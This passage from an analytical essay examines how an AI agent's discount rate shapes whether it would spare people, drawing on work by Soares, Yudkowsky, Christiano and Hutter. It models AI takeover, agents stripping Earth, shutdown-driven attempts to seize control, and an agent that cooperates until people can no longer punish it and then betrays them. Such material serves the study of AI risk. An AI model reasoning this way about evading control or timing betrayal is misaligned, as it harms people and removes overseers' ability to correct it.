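The first half of this argument is arithmetic, and it is correct for some agents. But concluding that an agent will treat humans badly because their welfare is a small share of the total requires a further premise about what the agent wants.

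### How small is the share?

If an agent gets the same amount of value every year, the first n years account for 1 − γⁿ of its discounted total.

| Discount rate | First 100 years | First 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1% a year | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% a year | 1% | 9.5% |
| None, over a billion years | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

The next century accounts for nearly all the total value for an agent that discounts at 3% a year, but one ten-millionth of it for an agent that does not discount and expects a billion-year future.

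The near future's share of total value falls because the total grows. The present keeps its weight, but later gains can outweigh larger losses in the near future. For example, a plan might make the first century worse but raise value by 1% in every year after that. At a discount rate of 3%, the agent would give up less than a week of value at today's level for the later improvement. At 0.01%, the improvement is worth about 99 years of value at today's level, so the agent would give up almost the entire first century.

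A patient agent is therefore more willing to sacrifice the near future, but only if the sacrifice affects something in the far future. Otherwise, it has as much reason as any other agent to avoid a loss today.

### When value grows

Growth counteracts discounting. If value grows at a yearly rate g, the agent weighs the years roughly as if value were constant and its discount rate were ρ − g. With 2% growth, the first century's share of total discounted value drops from 95% to about 62% for an agent with a 3% discount rate.

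If the growth rate g is higher than the discount rate ρ, each year counts for more than the one before, so the far future makes up most of the total discounted value. For an agent that discounts at 1% a year and expects 2% annual growth for 1,000 years, the first century contributes less than one ten-thousandth of the total. If the growth never stopped, the total would be infinite.

Growth of this kind has to stop, at least for anything made of matter. At 2% a year, value would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Tarsney (2020) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the endless exponential growth in standard economic models is growth in consumption rather than welfare. Under a common assumption about how consumption turns into welfare, each person's welfare has a ceiling, so total welfare in the long run grows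 no faster than the population.

Expansion through space is slower than exponential growth. Tarsney models a civilization that spreads outwards from Earth at a constant speed. The stars it has reached fill a sphere, and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so after the early years the civilization's resources grow roughly as the cube of time. He multiplies the value at each date by e^(−rt), where r is the rate of events that wipe out the effect of an earlier action, such as a self-destructive war. This is a hazard rate, but a discount rate ρ has the same effect on the total:

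value counted in year t ∝ t³e^(−ρt)

However small ρ is, the discounted value of each year rises at first because of the cubic growth, then falls because of the exponential discount. It peaks after 3/ρ years, which is year 300 at a rate of 1% and year 3,000 at 0.1%. The total over all years is proportional to 6/ρ⁴, so cutting the discount rate to a tenth makes the agent's future worth 10,000 times as much, whereas a constant stream would become worth only 10 times as much.

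If the stream of value grows cubically, the first century accounts for about 35% of the total discounted value at a discount rate of 3%, about 2% at a rate of 1%, and about four millionths at a rate of 0.1%. At 1%, most of the discounted value of a constant stream falls within the first century, but almost all the discounted value of the cubic stream comes later.

A discount rate can also be too small to matter in practice. Tarsney gives the example of proton decay. If protons have a half-life of 10³⁰ years, matter disappears at a rate equivalent to a yearly discount of about 7 × 10⁻³¹. This discount would eventually outweigh any cubic growth, but it would make no difference to a plan covering the next billion years.

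### What is within reach

The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Even if a probe travelled there at almost the speed of light, the 1% agent would weight the outcome at about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for any amount of matter to offset. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, according to the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). To this agent, the ones beyond our own are worth practically nothing.

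An agent with a 1% annual discount rate would care about only a small part of our own galaxy. In the cubic model, 99% of the value falls within about 1,000 years, and by then an expanding civilization could have covered at most about a hundredth of the Milky Way's width.

Whether the 1% agent would have to live off the Sun and its planets, in direct competition with people, depends on how fast it can travel. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years, as *on eating the sun* notes, and the next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe would take 425 years to reach Proxima, and the agent would discount the star to about 1.5% of its value. At 10%, the trip would take 42 years and the star would keep about two-thirds of its value.

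There are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light-year in the Sun's neighbourhood. If each produces value at the same rate as the Sun once the agent arrives, and the agent travels at 10% of the speed of light, their discounted values add up to about 100 times the Sun's. Most of these stars are smaller than the Sun, so the true figure is lower. The Sun is worth more than all the others combined only if the agent travels more slowly than about 2 or 3% of the speed of light. For an agent that discounts at 10% a year, that limit rises to between a fifth and a third of the speed of light.

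Earth is a small part of the total, with about three millionths of the Sun's mass and about half a billionth of its light, but it is the part the agent can use first. This makes Earth matter more to agents with higher discount rates. If building industry away from Earth takes ten years, those years account for about 9% of the discounted value of a constant stream at a rate of 1%, 26% at 3% and 61% at 10%.

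### An agent that uses whatever it does not value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) into a mathematical model and applied it to the place where people live.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Actions can use up or produce resources, and resources from one region can be used for actions in another. The agent scores each region by its final state and adds up the scores. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the final states, so the model has no discounting. People live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to that region, which means it gives every possible final state there the same score.

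Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it pays back whatever it uses and also yields something new. Building solar panels is an example, because it uses energy at first and the panels later return more. If the agent has a cheap lunch in people's region, and the proceeds would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from people's region. A strategy that leaves the region alone cannot be optimal, because it gets the same score for that region and a lower score elsewhere.

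A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about people's region. Let Δu be the most that the region's state can change the agent's total score. If the region's resources would improve the result elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal strategy still takes some of them.

These theorems establish only that the agent takes something, which might be so little that people would hardly notice. The more alarming result comes from an example in which each region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If people's region has four bits, the agent gives that region no weight, and there are at least four 0s elsewhere, the agent will burn at least three of the bits in people's region.

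If the agent gives people's region some weight, it burns bits there or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. Suppose the people who live there want the pattern 0110. Neither agent gives it to them, because valuing the number of 1s in a region is different from valuing what its inhabitants want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could have reason to strip Earth even if, as people sometimes object, it would find far more energy elsewhere. It can mine the asteroids and strip Earth too, as long as stripping Earth yields more resources than it uses. They think there would be a net gain, because a square metre of Earth's surface receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and a square metre of land holds on average around 10⁸ joules in living matter.

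The answer is sound for an agent with no concern for people, but the model makes the agent's task easy because the agent plans perfectly and neither people nor rival agents respond to its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple and does not show when an agent with limited abilities would behave this way.

Adding a discount rate to the model would also make the agent reject some projects with slow returns, so a more patient agent finds more things worth taking from people. For example, an agent in the model counts a project as a gain if it uses one unit of energy today and returns two units in 20 years. An agent that discounts at more than about 3.5% a year would not, because it values two units in 20 years less than one today.

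### What it costs to spare people

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, the AI would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not spare the sunlight just because the loss is small, as Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

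Yudkowsky disputes the claim that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's resources. An agent that lets sunlight through to Earth has slightly less of everything else it wants. Having abundant energy makes that loss small but gives the agent no reason to accept it. If the agent did want people to live, he adds, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, and that is a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

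Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes the same case for an entirely indifferent AI. Such an AI could kill people without wanting their bodies for fuel, because they would freeze if it enclosed the Sun. Energy from living things could still speed up its early work, and a faster start would let its probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe makes them inaccessible. Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same general conclusion in their 2025 book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*.

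The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI, by closer to a month than a year, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the environment people depend on. By comparison, he called the energy in living things a rounding error. A rough calculation supports this. If living things hold about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, burning all of them would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a millisecond.

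Christiano argued that when so few resources are at stake, even a very weak preference about people would determine what happens to them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI might likewise care slightly about the civilization that made it. But a slight preference for people to die would be just as decisive.

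The two sides partly agree. Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for humans could kill people for their resources, but he thinks other causes of death are more likely. One is war between AI systems, where gaining a few days on a rival could matter enormously even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doubts that this would save actual people, because the AI might prefer an improved imitation, just as humans who preserve nature might also want to redesign it. The bit model shows how this could happen.

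Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to have a slight concern of the right kind for people. Soares thinks giving an AI this concern is almost as hard as getting its goals entirely right. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody can be confident a mind would care nothing for people. He seems right about that, but his examples of human generosity are weak evidence about AI systems, which may acquire their preferences very differently.

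Soares's point about a rival superintelligence is easier to answer if the AI is far stronger than people. Carl Shulman, who also studies the effects of advanced AI, replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. An AI that has only just gained an advantage over people can't rely on having such guards, and Christiano too thinks that weak systems might kill many people during a takeover.

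Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. One reply was that Arnault chooses which causes he gives to, and a superintelligence might see humanity as just one of countless possible causes. Another reader pointed out that caring a little may not be enough. If an AI values someone's survival at $1, it won't keep them alive while it takes Earth apart, because a sealed habitat with air and food would cost more than that.

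Whether an agent spares people depends on how its concern for them compares with what it could gain by harming them. We can't infer either from people's share of total value. If that share is tiny, people are easy to overlook, but the gain from harming them may be tiny too. An agent with a little concern for people may refuse such a gain, while one with no concern will take any gain above zero.

Estimates of how often each case would occur are guesses. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover leads to billions of deaths at about 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%, with perhaps a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. He called his original numbers extremely rough.

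### Surviving without control

Even if an agent's slight concern for people is enough to save them, it may leave them with very little of the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely outcome of building AI on the present course. In this outcome, AI systems take almost all of the reachable universe, and humanity survives on a tiny part of it, possibly with excellent lives.

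The essay gives a reason to expect that humans who survive would live well. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, and cheap methods of getting it are cruel. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no such motive to mistreat them. If it wanted them to survive at all, it could look after them well with hardly any extra resources. The essay draws a comparison with a civilization of intelligent octopuses, arguing that people probably wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk. AI systems might pick up a similar attitude because developers train them on human writing.

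People still lose a great deal in this outcome, because matter is limited and a small share of it would eventually restrict how long humanity could last and what people could become. Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, covered in a later section, concerns losses on this scale. A commenter on the essay thought the balance fragile, since people would die out if AI systems valued them a little less and would have a real share of power if AI systems valued them a little more.

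The outcome might not include anyone alive today either. In a reply, the essay's author accepts that a superintelligence that was stingy enough could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, once that became convenient. An agent can therefore care about humanity's long-term survival without caring whether any particular person survives.

### Is a moderately patient agent more dangerous than a fully patient one?

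Christiano's low estimate of what an agent would lose by sparing people applies to an agent that discounts very little or not at all. At higher discount rates, delay causes a larger loss. If sparing people sets back all the agent's plans by a month, the agent loses about one part in 12,000 of its total value at an annual discount rate of 0.1%, one part in 1,200 at 1% and one part in 130 at 10%. The loss at 1% is somewhere between a million and a billion times larger than Christiano's estimate.

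He himself lists high discount rates among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people, because such an AI would not want to delay expanding into space. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point, that an AI with some discount rate might care more about finishing its immediate projects than about people's long-term survival. If an agent would give up a millionth of everything it has to keep people alive, it would spare them if it did not discount, but would refuse to wait for them at a discount rate of 1%, or even 0.1%. The agent could shorten the delay by building first on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids, where launching material is easier.

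A very impatient agent may also be harmless, because it would not start huge projects whose benefits arrive late. Suppose a ring of solar collectors takes 10 units of value to build now and yields 1 unit a year from year 20 onwards. That yield is worth about 83 units today at a discount rate of 1% and 19 at 3%, but less than 2 at 10%, so an agent with a 10% rate would not build the ring. In this example, the threat to people is greatest at rates in between, where the agent is patient enough to start huge projects but too impatient to delay them.

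All of this assumes that the agent's concern for people is a share of what it has, like a promise to give away 1% of one's income. Concern could also have a fixed size. For example, an agent might value humanity's survival as much as the use of ten stars, however many stars it can reach. If it doesn't discount and can reach 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, even a trillionth of the total is about 400 million stars, so ten stars' worth of concern would be far too little to justify the delay. But if it discounts at 1% and travels at a tenth of the speed of light, it has only about 100 stars' worth at stake. Waiting a month would lose it less than a tenth of one star's worth, so it would wait.

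A moderately patient agent is therefore more dangerous than a very patient one if its concern for humans grows with its wealth, and less dangerous otherwise. Human generosity seems to grow with wealth, since rich people and countries tend to give more than poor ones. Christiano's argument depends on the same being true of AI systems, because he compares shares of resources rather than amounts.

For an agent with no concern for people, patience affects when it uses Earth more than whether it does. At a discount rate of 1%, leaving Earth's resources untouched for a century would reduce their value to the agent by 63%, so it has reason to hurry. At 0.001%, the same wait would reduce their value by about 0.1%. Even a small risk in acting at once could therefore give the patient agent reason to leave people alone for a century, but it would still have a use for the planet afterwards.

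## What happens when an agent does not discount at all?

The undiscounted futures considered so far ended after a billion years. If the future never ends, adding up value may give no usable answer. A plan that yields one unit of value every year forever has an infinite total, and so does a plan that yields two. An agent that maximises total value then has no reason to prefer the second plan, or to reject a third in which people suffer for a century before the good years begin. If gains and losses of one unit alternate forever, the running total switches between 1 and 0 and never settles.

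Some agents that do discount have the same problem. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt) fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, as Lattimore and Hutter note.

Even if an agent does not discount, a known risk that the stream of welfare will end makes its expected total finite, because the risk works like a discount rate. A risk of one in a billion per year is enough. But if the agent assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to a good stream that never ends, its expected total is infinite again.

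### An end date or an average

The simplest solution is to give the agent a fixed lifetime, as in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). This works like the hard cut-off described earlier. The next century has 10% of the weight when 1,000 years remain and 50% when 200 remain, so the agent becomes more short-sighted as it ages. In its last year, it would accept any harm to later generations for a slight gain before the deadline. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, adds that designers often don't know the lifetime in advance, because how long people run a system may depend on how well it performs.

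The agent could instead maximise its average value per step over an endless future. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) raises the objection that such an agent can do anything for the first k steps and follow the best policy afterwards, and its average will often be the same, because a finite number of steps cannot change an average over infinitely many steps. The next century of human life therefore has a weight of exactly zero, unless something in it changes the long run.

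An agent that maximizes the long-run average can be indifferent to a century of suffering, even if its only goal is human welfare. Suppose an ordinary year scores 1, and the agent could put people through a century that scores −1,000 a year. That century lowers the average by about 0.1 over the first million years, by 0.0001 over the first billion, and by nothing in the limit. The agent would have no objection to it, and would prefer it if it brought any permanent improvement, however small. The agent would still try to prevent human extinction, because extinction lowers the value of every later year, but it would not mind what happens to any particular generation.

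The long-run average may also fail to exist. Hutter describes a stream of ones and zeros in which each run is twice as long as the last, such as one good year, two bad, four good, eight bad and so on. The average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

### Comparing plans directly

In the 1960s, economists studying growth developed the *overtaking criterion*, a rule for comparing plans without calculating a total over all time. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total stays ahead. If two plans for human welfare differ only in the next century, the one with more welfare in that century is better, so that century has its full weight. A permanent gain still justifies any temporary loss, because the gain eventually outweighs it.

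The criterion can't rank every pair of plans. Suppose plan A gives people one unit more than plan B in the first century, two less in the second, two more in the third, and so on. A's cumulative lead alternates between 1 and −1, so neither plan stays ahead permanently.

Another approach is to compare plans at a discount factor γ below 1 and find which is better as γ approaches 1. The next century's share of the value of a constant stream then shrinks towards zero, but a difference confined to that century keeps almost its full size, so it settles the choice only between plans that are equally good in the long run. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 units of welfare from people over the next century and then adds 0.001 units every year. An agent with an effective horizon of 100,000 years values the later gain at about 100 units and rejects the plan. An agent with a horizon of ten million years values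 the gain at about 10,000 units and accepts the plan, as does every more patient agent.

### The agent that always waits

The agent that looked only two steps ahead kept postponing a reward because it changed its plans. Without discounting, an agent can postpone a reward forever even if its plans are consistent. In Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward at step k is (k−1)/k. It gets 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. With a lifetime of m steps, the agent does best to wait until step m. The wait grows with m, and in the limit the agent never collects the reward.

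Discounting solves this for any γ below 1. The reward at step k is worth γᵏ(k−1)/k at the start, so waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as γ is above 1 − 1/k². The agent therefore waits about 1/√(1−γ) steps, which is 10 at γ = 0.99, 100 at γ = 0.9999 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999999. Each of these agents does well, but as γ approaches 1, their policies approach waiting forever. Hutter concludes that designers would have to fix γ in advance, and asks how they should choose it.

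The other rules don't produce a best date to collect the reward either. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward doesn't care whether it collects, since a single reward leaves the average at zero. Under the overtaking criterion, collecting at any date after the first is better than never collecting, but collecting one date later is always better still.

Hutter gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays have value. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer it will live, the longer it should work before resting, so an immortal agent works forever. It would do better to alternate two days of work with four days off, which would make two thirds of its days holidays.

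In these examples the agent loses the reward, but people could lose it instead. Suppose an agent wants people to live well and controls a fund that will do more good the longer it grows. If the agent does not discount and has no deadline, paying out later is always better than paying out now, so it might keep investing and never help anyone.

In practice, growth slows and investment opportunities run out, which would give the agent a reason to stop waiting. It could also settle for a plan that is nearly the best, such as collecting 99.9% of the possible reward at step 1,000, but its goal doesn't specify how close is close enough.

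Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid discounting by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The sum of rewards then always exists, and any preference for earlier rewards is built into the rewards themselves. Lattimore and Hutter instead state that an undiscounted agent has an optimal policy if the expected remaining reward approaches zero over time under every policy.

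The waiting problem satisfies both conditions and still has no best plan. Its total reward is always below 1. Under any given plan, the agent either collects at some date and gets nothing afterwards, or never collects and gets nothing at all. Lattimore and Hutter's condition therefore seems too weak as written. It would be enough to require that the most the agent could still gain under *any* plan fades to zero, which rules out the waiting problem. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence still works because it only has to score each agent, but no agent can get the highest possible score in this environment.

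### Why no rule does everything

It may seem only fair to treat all times equally (a later section covers the moral case). In 1960, however, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a ranking of infinite streams that meets a few plausible conditions must favour earlier value in at least some cases. In 1965, another economist, Peter Diamond, published a sharper result. He showed that no ranking of all infinite streams can do these three things together:

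- treat times equally, so that swapping the values of two years makes a stream neither better nor worse
- count a stream as better if one year improves and no year gets worse
- be continuous, so that tiny changes in every year's value cannot cause a sudden jump in the ranking

To see why, suppose year 1 has a value of 1, and every fraction from 0 up to 1 appears in some later year. Take ten later years with the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Shuffle the values so that year 1 gets 0 and each of the other ten years moves up by 0.1. If all times count equally, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. The same holds if year 1 drops to 0 and a thousand later years each gain 0.001, or a million each gain a millionth. By continuity, the stream must also be no worse if people in year 1 lose everything and the later years gain nothing, which contradicts the second requirement.

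Each rule above has a drawback. Discounting gives more weight to earlier years, and a fixed lifetime leaves out what happens after the end date. An average gives no weight to improvements that don't last, and overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings can meet the other two requirements if one gives up continuity. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so a designer could not program one into an agent. But an agent only has to rank the plans open to it, which makes this problem less serious. The overtaking criterion may be enough if those plans settle into steady patterns, although it can still fail to find a best plan, as it does in the waiting problem.

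### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter ran into these problems while developing AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter writes that the choice of horizon is the only significant arbitrary element in the model.

Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting for a universal definition of intelligence because its effective horizon is fixed, and some tasks will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They find weights of 1/t² more promising, where t is the number of steps since the start of the agent's life.

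Hutter uses the nearly identical weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are easier to add up. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so the weights from step k onwards add up to exactly 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half that, 1/(2k). An agent of age k therefore has half its remaining weight in the next k steps. Its effective horizon equals its age if we define the horizon as the span that holds half the weight, and is about 1.7 times its age by the 63% measure used earlier. Hutter remarks that people seem similar, since someone aged k years rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

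The table shows what these weights imply if one step is a year. The second column gives the discount rate between the current year and the next, which is 2/k. The third assumes a constant stream of value. The last uses the earlier model of an attempt to take control. It assumes that the yearly chance of shutdown is 1%, that making the attempt does not itself reduce the value the agent receives, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing.

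| Age of agent | Current discount rate | Next century's share of remaining weight | Chance of success needed to take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 91% | 80% |
| 100 years | 2% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.02% | 1% | 1% |

The agent could therefore treat people very differently as it ages, even though its preferences never change. The earlier health programme for technicians uses 10 units now and yields 1 unit a year from next year on. An agent of age k values that yield at exactly k units, so it would refuse the programme at age 5 and run it at age 15. It would also start building the ring of solar collectors at age 20. If people tested the agent at age 10, they would find that it cares mostly about the next few decades. Their results would be a poor guide to its behaviour at age 1,000, unless they also knew its weights.

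The weights 1/t² avoid a fixed time scale, but the exponent 2 is still a choice. Lowering it to 1.1 lengthens the span that holds half the weight from the agent's age to about 1,000 times that age. With weights of 1/(t ln² t), the span grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, so a 100-year-old agent would look about 10,000 years ahead.

Hutter thinks a horizon proportional to age might be enough for all practical purposes, but he is uneasy about limiting an ideal agent this way. He favours weights of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the number k. These weights give the longest horizon for which the total is guaranteed to be finite and a program can approximate it from below. The horizon eventually grows faster than any computable function. He adds that an agent with these weights can still imitate a more short-sighted one if the rewards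 shrink faster.

These weights depend on how simple a date is to describe as well as how distant it is. A short program can produce the number 1,000,000, so the millionth step gets more weight than most of the steps around it. An agent that valued human welfare would therefore care more about people living at that step. The weights also depend on the programming language, and no program can compute K for every number, so there is no definite figure for the next century's share.

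Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. It might be unimportant as long as the horizon is very long and simple to specify, such as 2^(2^16) steps, or it might be central to planning. For people, the choice could matter enormously. If an agent had a fixed lifetime of 2^(2^16) years, the next century would get about 10⁻¹⁹⁷²⁶ of the weight it puts on the future. For a 100-year-old agent with weights of 1/t², the next century would get half.

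### Which of these agents keep to their plans?

By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, discount weights that stay attached to fixed dates are time-consistent. These include a fixed lifetime, weights of 1/t² counted from the agent's start, and weights of 2^(−K(k)). An agent that restarts the 1/t² curve from the present at every step becomes time-inconsistent.

Whether a growing horizon does harm therefore depends on what makes it grow. A footnote in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* mentions an agent that, at step k, counts all rewards up to step k², and that can perform very badly. In the waiting problem, this agent would plan at step 10 to collect at step 100, and at step 100 to collect at step 10,000. An agent with fixed weights of 1/t² also has a growing horizon, but it collects at step 2.

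Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans if the total change in its weights is small. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors or ignoring everything beyond a very distant date, therefore do little damage.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) disagree in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, arguing that rationality doesn't require economists' standard form of discounting and that a rational artificial general intelligence would probably not have time-consistent preferences. Such an agent would know that its future self will disagree with it, so it could not simply trust that self to carry out its plans.

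An agent that predicts its own later choices can avoid the worst results, but its preferences at different times still conflict. If the agent that looks two steps ahead knows how it will choose later, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two plans that it would have no reason to abandon at any step. In one it takes a reward of 1/2 immediately, and in the other it takes 2/3 a step later. It no longer waits forever, but it still can't commit itself to the larger rewards that come afterwards.

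### Does intelligence favour any discount function?

Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has 90 units and the second only 36. The second catches up after 640 steps and then stays ahead. With geometric discounting, the second agent does better overall only if γ is above about 0.9983. The way the judge weighs early and late rewards therefore determines which agent is more successful and which looks more intelligent. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* makes the same point, and treats it as a reason to build a preference about timing into the test.

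Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, regards discounting as a mass of arbitrary decisions with no known intrinsic connection to intelligence. To compare two agents, he counts each environment as a vote for whichever agent earns more in it, and uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object, to decide which groups of environments win. One person could choose an ultrafilter that favours environments where rewards fade quickly, and another could choose differently. The choice is still arbitrary, but it isn't part of the definition of intelligence.

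Alexander's view fits the earlier point that a rational agent can have a pure time preference. A superintelligence with γ = 0.5 per year could predict how its actions would affect people a century from now and still give those effects a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰.

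## When does a long horizon give an agent reason to look after people?

An agent that wants only digits of π may still have reason to treat people well if they can help or hinder it. People help or hinder it later, in response to what it does now, so a myopic agent ignores these effects. A patient agent takes them into account for as long as people's response affects its progress toward its goal.

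### Repeated dealings

Game theorists study this kind of situation with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two sides each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Let the agent's payoff be R = 3 if both cooperate, T = 5 if it betrays people who cooperate, P = 1 if both betray, and 0 if it cooperates and people betray it. In a single round, the agent gets more by betraying, whether people cooperate (5 instead of 3) or betray (1 instead of 0). If people face the same payoffs, both sides betray and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

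Repetition can change the agent's choice. Let people cooperate until the agent betrays them once, and never again after that. An agent that always cooperates gets R/(1−γ) in total. One that betrays people now gets T this round and P in every later round, or T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying both totals by 1−γ shows that cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, which rearranges to

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

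With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and betrayal 5.4.

If each round lasts a year, the same condition is ρ ≤ (R−P)/(T−R). An agent that betrays people gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later year, so it cooperates at any discount rate up to 100% a year. The condition is this easy to meet only because people notice the betrayal at once. If they take n years to notice, the agent collects 5 units in each of those years, and the condition becomes γⁿ ≥ 0.5. A ten-year delay lowers the highest discount rate at which the agent cooperates to about 7%, and a century's delay lowers it to 0.7%. The threat of punishment therefore deters slow, hidden harms only if the agent is patient.

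Patience makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If each side expects the other to betray it in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient it is. Cooperation here also means only what people insist on in return for their own cooperation, which may be much less than a good life. (The next section covers how the two sides might divide the gains.)

### When people can no longer punish

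The agent's payoff after a betrayal, P, is low because people can retaliate, for example by refusing to work or cutting its power supply. P rises as the agent grows stronger or needs people less. The table keeps T at 5 and R at 3.

| Agent's yearly payoff after betrayal | Lowest γ for cooperation | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 5% |
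| 2.99 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 3 or more | none | none |

Up to a point, the more patient an agent is, the less power people need over its payoff to make it cooperate. An agent that discounts at 0.1% a year will cooperate even if people can lower its payoff only from 3 to 2.998, because it expects that small loss would last a very long time.

If the payoff after a betrayal is 3 or more, betrayal is worth more than cooperation however patient the agent is. With a payoff of 4, betrayal is worth 41 and cooperation 30 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 401 and 300. The gain from betrayal rises from 11 to 101, so a more patient agent has more reason to betray people.

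Cooperation can also collapse long before people lose their power. Suppose both sides know that people will be unable to punish the agent after year 20. From year 21 the agent will betray them whatever happened earlier, so it has nothing to lose by betraying them in year 20. People can foresee this, so they won't cooperate in year 20 either. But then nothing that happens in year 19 can affect year 20, so both sides betray in year 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Game theorists call this *unravelling*. The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, so it applies to even the most patient agent.

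If the agent alone foresees the date, people keep cooperating until it betrays them. With two years left, the agent gets 5 units and then 1 if it betrays them immediately, or 3 and then 5 if it waits a year. Waiting is better if γ is above 0.5, and the comparison is the same in every earlier year. The patient agent therefore cooperates for 19 years and betrays people in the twentieth. An impatient agent would betray them in the first year, while they could still respond.

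Uncertainty about when people will lose their ability to punish the agent can keep cooperation from unravelling. If there is a constant 5% chance of this each year, the agent's effective discount factor falls from γ to 0.95γ, and it cooperates until the loss happens as long as 0.95γ is at least 0.5. But if both sides agree on a latest possible date, the unravelling argument applies again, working backward from that date.

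*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are considering switching it off. The AI considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared shutdown, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later adds the flourishing of humanity.

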